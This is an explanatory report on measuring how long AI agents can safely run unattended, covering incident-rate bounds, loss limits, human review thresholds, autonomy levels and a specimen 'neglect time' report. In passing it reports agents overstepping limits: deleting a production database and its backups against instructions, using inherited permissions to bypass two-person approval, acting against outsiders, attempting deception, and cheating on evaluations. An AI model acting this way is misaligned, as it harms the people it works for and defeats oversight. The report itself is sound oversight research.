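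A hundred agents running at once would accumulate the required hours in less than two weeks, but their hours can be added together only if conditions are similar and a fault in one agent doesn't spread to the others. Changing the model, giving it a new tool or setting it a different kind of task can change the rate, making the earlier hours weak evidence of the new rate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing in advance can't cover every way an agent might fail, because developers build agents to work flexibly across many uses.

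The five models with no incidents at AISI show that a short clean record is weak evidence of a low incident rate. Their 44 runs put an upper bound of about 7% per run on that rate, barely below the 8% for all the models together. The five models averaged about nine runs each, so the upper bound for any single model is close to 30%.

An hour also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a problem. OpenAI's agents might have seemed to have a clean record in Australia for weeks after 19 June. If an operator detects only half of all incidents, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

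People tend to take much more comfort from an uneventful record than it justifies. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and praised it in videos. On his last trip, the system was engaged for 37 of the 41 minutes before the car drove under a truck, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. Even 300 hours without trouble would have shown only that dangerous failures probably happened less than once in 100 hours.

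### Making mistakes cheaper

An operator can also make errors less costly instead of checking more often. Suppose backups that the agent can't reach cut the instant loss in the invented example from €100,000 to €5,000. At one such error in 1,000 hours, the expected loss is €5 per hour. This leaves €5 for ordinary errors, so the operator can stay away for 2 hours. With the €100,000 loss, no interval was short enough. The company that lost its database in nine seconds had backups too, but the agent was able to delete them.

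Sandboxes similarly limit damage, but only inside them. AISI's agents acted against outsiders through the internet access their sandbox allowed, and none tried to break out. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make a similar point about reversible actions in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. An operator can restore a code repository to an earlier state but can't take back a message the agent has sent.

Automated monitors can find errors sooner, and some can block an action before it takes effect. If a monitor blocked 90% of the instant €100,000 errors, their expected cost would drop from €100 to €10 per hour, which is still the whole limit. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre agrees that finding incidents afterwards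 will not be enough.

An agent can make fewer serious errors by stopping to ask before risky steps, but only if someone reads and answers its questions. Requests may have to wait in a queue, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who approve many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend saving human attention for actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, are highly uncertain, or affect other people.

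Wang and colleagues give examples of such safeguards failing. A coding agent deleted a company founder's production database even though he had told it not to change anything. An agent at Amazon inherited an engineer's permissions, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Outsiders also have trouble judging which safeguards an agent has. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, chosen for their technical detail. Forty clearly showed how the agent gets access to its tools, but only 6 showed where in its work a person or a rule can stop it, and 2 showed how to recover from a wrong action. Developers may have controls they don't describe, and the audit didn't test how well any control works. To include a safeguard in the loss formula,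 an operator would therefore have to measure its effect on their own system.

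## What should a measurement of an AI agent's unattended running report?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, or READY, which starts from the reliability a company needs and works out how much human review it would take to get there. Most of the team works at Scale AI, a company that sells evaluation services.

One trial used audits of patient records. The agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gives its confidence as a percentage. The hospital accepts any answer whose confidence meets a set threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

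The researchers ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases and graded every answer. For each system, they used half of the cases to find the confidence threshold that met a reliability target with the least review. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if it cleared the target with 95% confidence, so an estimate slightly above the target wasn't enough.

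The separate test matters because the threshold that looks best on one set of cases scores well partly by luck. To allow for this, Chatrath and colleagues aimed 5 percentage points above the target when choosing a threshold. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin passed the separate test, compared with only 46% of those chosen without it.

The reliability they calculate belongs to the agent and its reviewers together:

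reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of answers that the hospital accepts without review, *a* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. Nobody reviewed any cases, so the researchers assumed *h* was 90%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the hospital would accept 70.4% of the answers, of which 83.7% were right. Overall accuracy would then be 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 86%.

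| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent for review, with a target of 76% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower 95% confidence bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Lowest value of *h* at which the system still qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The two agents are 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews. If each review takes 10 minutes (an assumption, since nobody timed them), GPT-5.4 requires 392 minutes of a clinician's time per 100 cases, compared with 296 for the other agent.

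The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy.

Two other systems show why the share of cases sent for review isn't enough by itself. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases for review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold between them reached the target, so it qualified by sending every case to a clinician, which saves no work.

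### How firm is the difference?

The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 depends on the assumptions. With a target of 80%, they needed 41.6% and 59.2% review, but with a target of 76% and perfect reviewers, they needed 25.6% and 27.2%. Some of the gap may also arise because agents state confidence in round numbers, so the threshold can only move in steps. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Qwen still needed 61.9% review compared with MiniMax's 33.9%, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. The study therefore shows that accuracy is a poor guide to how much review an agent needs, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 will always need much more review than Sonnet 5.

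The 90% success rate for reviewers is the weakest part of the calculation. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' timed study, people correctly judged 73% to 77% of a web agent's answers. With reviewers at that level, Sonnet 5 would still qualify at its chosen threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not. Clinicians may do better on audits than those participants did on web tasks, but the cases that reach them are probably harder than average, and a reviewer who spots a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

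The amount of review also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent had made a disqualifying mistake in how it investigated the case, sometimes while reaching the right verdict. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the review needed rose to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4. (The paper's text calls both agents undeployable by this standard, but its own results show both qualifying.)

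All of these results come from one kind of work, and Scale AI staff also led development of the set of audit cases. Review happens only after the agent has finished, which suits an audit because a wrong verdict does no harm until somebody acts on it. It wouldn't suit a coding agent that can delete a database halfway through a job. Chatrath and colleagues allow for check-ins during a run in their mathematics, but they haven't tested any. Because a check-in changes what the agent does next, testing them would mean rerunning the agent for every policy instead of reusing saved answers.

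READY also does not measure time. It shows how many finished answers a person should review, but not how long an agent can work before someone should check on it.

### Five roles for the user

A developer can change how much attention an agent takes without changing what it can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper gives the example of an agent asked to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same at all five levels of autonomy.

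| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide up a plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's preferences and expertise |
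| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the agent's log and switch it off, but nothing else |

An autonomy level describes an agent's design, so it doesn't imply any particular neglect time. A developer can put a poor agent at level 5 by removing every way for the user to step in, and its work might fall below the user's threshold within two minutes. A much better agent at level 4 might stop after one minute to ask for approval, even though it could have worked well for another hour.

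Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the body would then run its own tests. A certificate would apply to one set of tools and one environment. If the agent gained a tool for changing databases, for example, it would face new situations where it should ask for approval, so the developer would have to renew the certificate.

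They suggest finding an agent's level by testing it with a user on standby. In the first round, the user gives no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate on all tasks, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the user gives approvals in the next round, then also answers questions, and so on until the agent reaches the required rate. If that rate is 80%, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when it can also consult the user would be at level 3.

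This procedure ties human involvement to a performance threshold, as Olsen and Goodrich did for robots. But it sorts agents by the kind of help they need, so one that needs one short answer and one that needs an hour of advice could both be at level 3. Timing the user's help would distinguish them and also give an interaction time.

A harder problem is that the result mixes design with capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep apart. An agent can fail the first round because its work is poor or because it is waiting for an approval that nobody gives, and the success rate doesn't show which. The procedure is also still a sketch, with no results from real agents.

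### Reading the code instead of running the agent

Running an agent to test it costs money and can do harm, as AISI's cybersecurity exercise showed. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by examining the code around the model instead. It scores applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models to tools and to each other, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: what actions the agents can take, what environment they run in, how freely they interact with each other, whether they consult a person, and how well a person can see what the agents are doing.

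A few of the agent's settings cover much of what a measurement should report. One determines whether the agent asks a person for input after every step, only when it is about to stop, or never. Another determines whether code runs directly on the user's computer or inside a container that protects the computer.

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest score for actions, usually because the agents could run any code they wrote, and seven got the highest score for not consulting a person. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For actions it was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which makes the code harder to judge.

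However, settings can be misleading. An agent that asks for input after every step may still carry on after a delay if its developer has set up an automatic reply. An inspector also can't tell from the code what an agent will do with its permissions. Inspection could have shown that AISI's agents had internet access, but not that one of them would try to deceive the maintainer of a software project. Code inspection is therefore a good way to check an agent's permissions, but not to measure how long its work stays acceptable.

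### Human independence is only one dimension

Feng and colleagues rate an agent by its user's role alone. In its 2005 framework for unmanned systems, such as robots and drones, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also considered the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment when setting levels of autonomy. According to Cihon and colleagues, NIST called a system fully autonomous if it was expected to accomplish its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention".

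By this standard, a robot that crosses an empty car park without help is less autonomous than one that crosses a wood without help, but Feng and colleagues' scale would put both at level 5. That works for a developer comparing two designs of the same agent for the same job, but not for a buyer comparing agents that do different jobs. Code inspection shows what an agent can reach, which is part of its environment, but not how hard its work is.

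*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, describes four scales of autonomy, including Feng and colleagues', none of which uses time. It also lists two ways to measure a human intervention rate, as the share of tasks in which a supervisor intervenes or as the number of interventions per step. Both are easy to calculate from a log, but they fall when an agent improves and also when its supervisor stops paying attention. An intervention rate is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has also checked the work done without intervention.

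### A specimen report

None of these proposals gives a neglect time, but each supplies something that a report of neglect time would need. The example report here is for an imaginary coding agent, and its numbers are invented.

A company chooses 200 jobs of the same kind, each taking the agent several hours. The agent does each job four times, and each time the company locks the user out for 10, 20, 40 or 80 minutes. The lockout starts right after a check-in, at a random point in the job, because the agent may be more likely to go wrong at some stages than at others. Two reviewers who don't know the length of the lockout then grade the work. They find it acceptable in 96% of the 10-minute lockouts, 91% of the 20-minute ones, 81% of the 40-minute ones and 59% of the 80-minute ones.

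| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent | One version of the model, with fixed instructions and tools; it consults its user at check-ins |
| Task class | Moving parts of an online shop's code to a new version of a software library |
| Environment | Sandbox with a copy of the code and its tests; no internet access |
| Permissions | May edit the copy and run tests; can't reach live systems, backups or customer data |
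| Performance threshold | Both reviewers agree that the job can be completed without undoing earlier work, and the agent has broken no rules; waiting for an answer counts as a failure |
| Neglect time at 95% success | 12 minutes (95% interval: under 10 to 18) |
| Neglect time at 90% success | 22 minutes (14 to 30) |
| Neglect time at 80% success | 42 minutes (31 to 52) |
| Check on new jobs | Acceptable in 96 of 100 lockouts of 14 minutes (lower 95% bound: 91%) |
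| Interaction time | 12 minutes on average: 2 to regain context, 7 to verify the work and 3 to give instructions |
| Errors caught | 42 of the 60 errors that testers planted |
| Loss limit | €15 per hour of running for serious errors; estimated loss below €12 |
| Void if | The model, instructions, tools, permissions, environment or type of job changes |

The report has to specify the agent's design because the same model could behave very differently with other settings. If the developer had set the agent to ask for approval before every action, it would have spent most lockouts waiting and failed nearly all of them.

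The task class needs to be narrow. OpenAI's agents did far better at some kinds of research work than at others, so an average across all kinds would mislead anyone who does only one. The environment also affects how hard the work is, since an agent that can run a good set of tests may notice mistakes it would otherwise miss.

The threshold determines what all the other numbers mean. In the specimen, an agent that cheats fails because it has broken a rule. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol changed enormously depending on how METR treated runs with cheating. The company in the specimen has deadlines, so it also counts an unanswered question as a failure. Without that rule, the same runs would give longer neglect times.

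The report gives several success rates because users differ in how many failures they can accept. The neglect time at 90% is 22 minutes, found by drawing a straight line between 91% at 20 minutes and 81% at 40 minutes. With 200 jobs, the success rate at each lockout length is uncertain. At 20 minutes, for example, the 95% interval runs from 86% to 94%. Drawing one line through the lower ends of these intervals and another through the upper ends gives the range of 14 to 30 minutes for the neglect time. The four runs of each job don't count as four separate jobs, because a job that is hard for an agent will probably be hard in every run.

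There is no entry for 99% because the agent did not reach that level even in the shortest lockouts, and extending a curve that far would be guesswork.

A cautious company that needs 90% success would check in every 14 minutes, the lower end of the range. It would then test that interval on 100 jobs not used to choose it, as Chatrath and colleagues did with their thresholds. If 96 results were acceptable, the lower bound on the success rate would be 91% and the interval would pass, but with 95 the bound would be 89.8% and it would fail.

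If an agent runs unattended for 14 minutes between 12-minute check-ins, fan-out is 1 + 14/12, or about 2.2, so one developer can handle two agents. Leaving out the 7 minutes of verification in each check-in would give 1 + 14/5, or 3.8, which rounds down to three agents.

The number of errors caught shows whether those 7 minutes of verification achieve anything. If reviewers caught every error at the next check-in, an error would go undiscovered for an average of 7 minutes of running. Because they catch 70%, the average is 13 minutes, or longer if they keep missing the same kind of error.

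The loss limit covers rare errors that barely affect a success rate. The agent ran for a total of 500 hours during the lockouts, and the reviewers, who also read the full logs, found no serious errors. If the runs were independent, this puts the rate of serious errors below 6 per 1,000 hours. The agent can reach only a copy of the code, so the company estimates that a serious error would cost at most €2,000. The expected loss is therefore less than €12 an hour. The company's estimate holds only while the agent can't reach live systems, so the report should list the agent's permissions alongside the expected loss.

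### When does the company have to measure again?

Not every change requires a new test. Chatrath and colleagues classify changes by what they affect, and their rules also apply to the specimen. If the company decides it needs 95% success instead of 90%, it can recalculate the check-in interval from the existing results, though it should test the new interval on fresh jobs. If it changes the threshold, reviewers can regrade the saved work, provided the records contain everything they need. If it changes the model, tools, environment or type of job, it has to run the agent again.

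Repeating the measurement takes a lot of reviewer time. If each verdict takes 7 minutes, two verdicts on each of 800 runs take about 187 hours, more than a month of full-time work. A company that updates its agent every few weeks is unlikely to do this for every update.

After a small update, it could repeat only the check on 100 new jobs, which would take about 23 hours of reviewing. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest a faster procedure for renewing a certificate after minor changes. But 100 lockouts of 14 minutes add up to only 23 hours of running. Even if nothing went wrong, the updated agent could still make a serious error about once every 8 hours.
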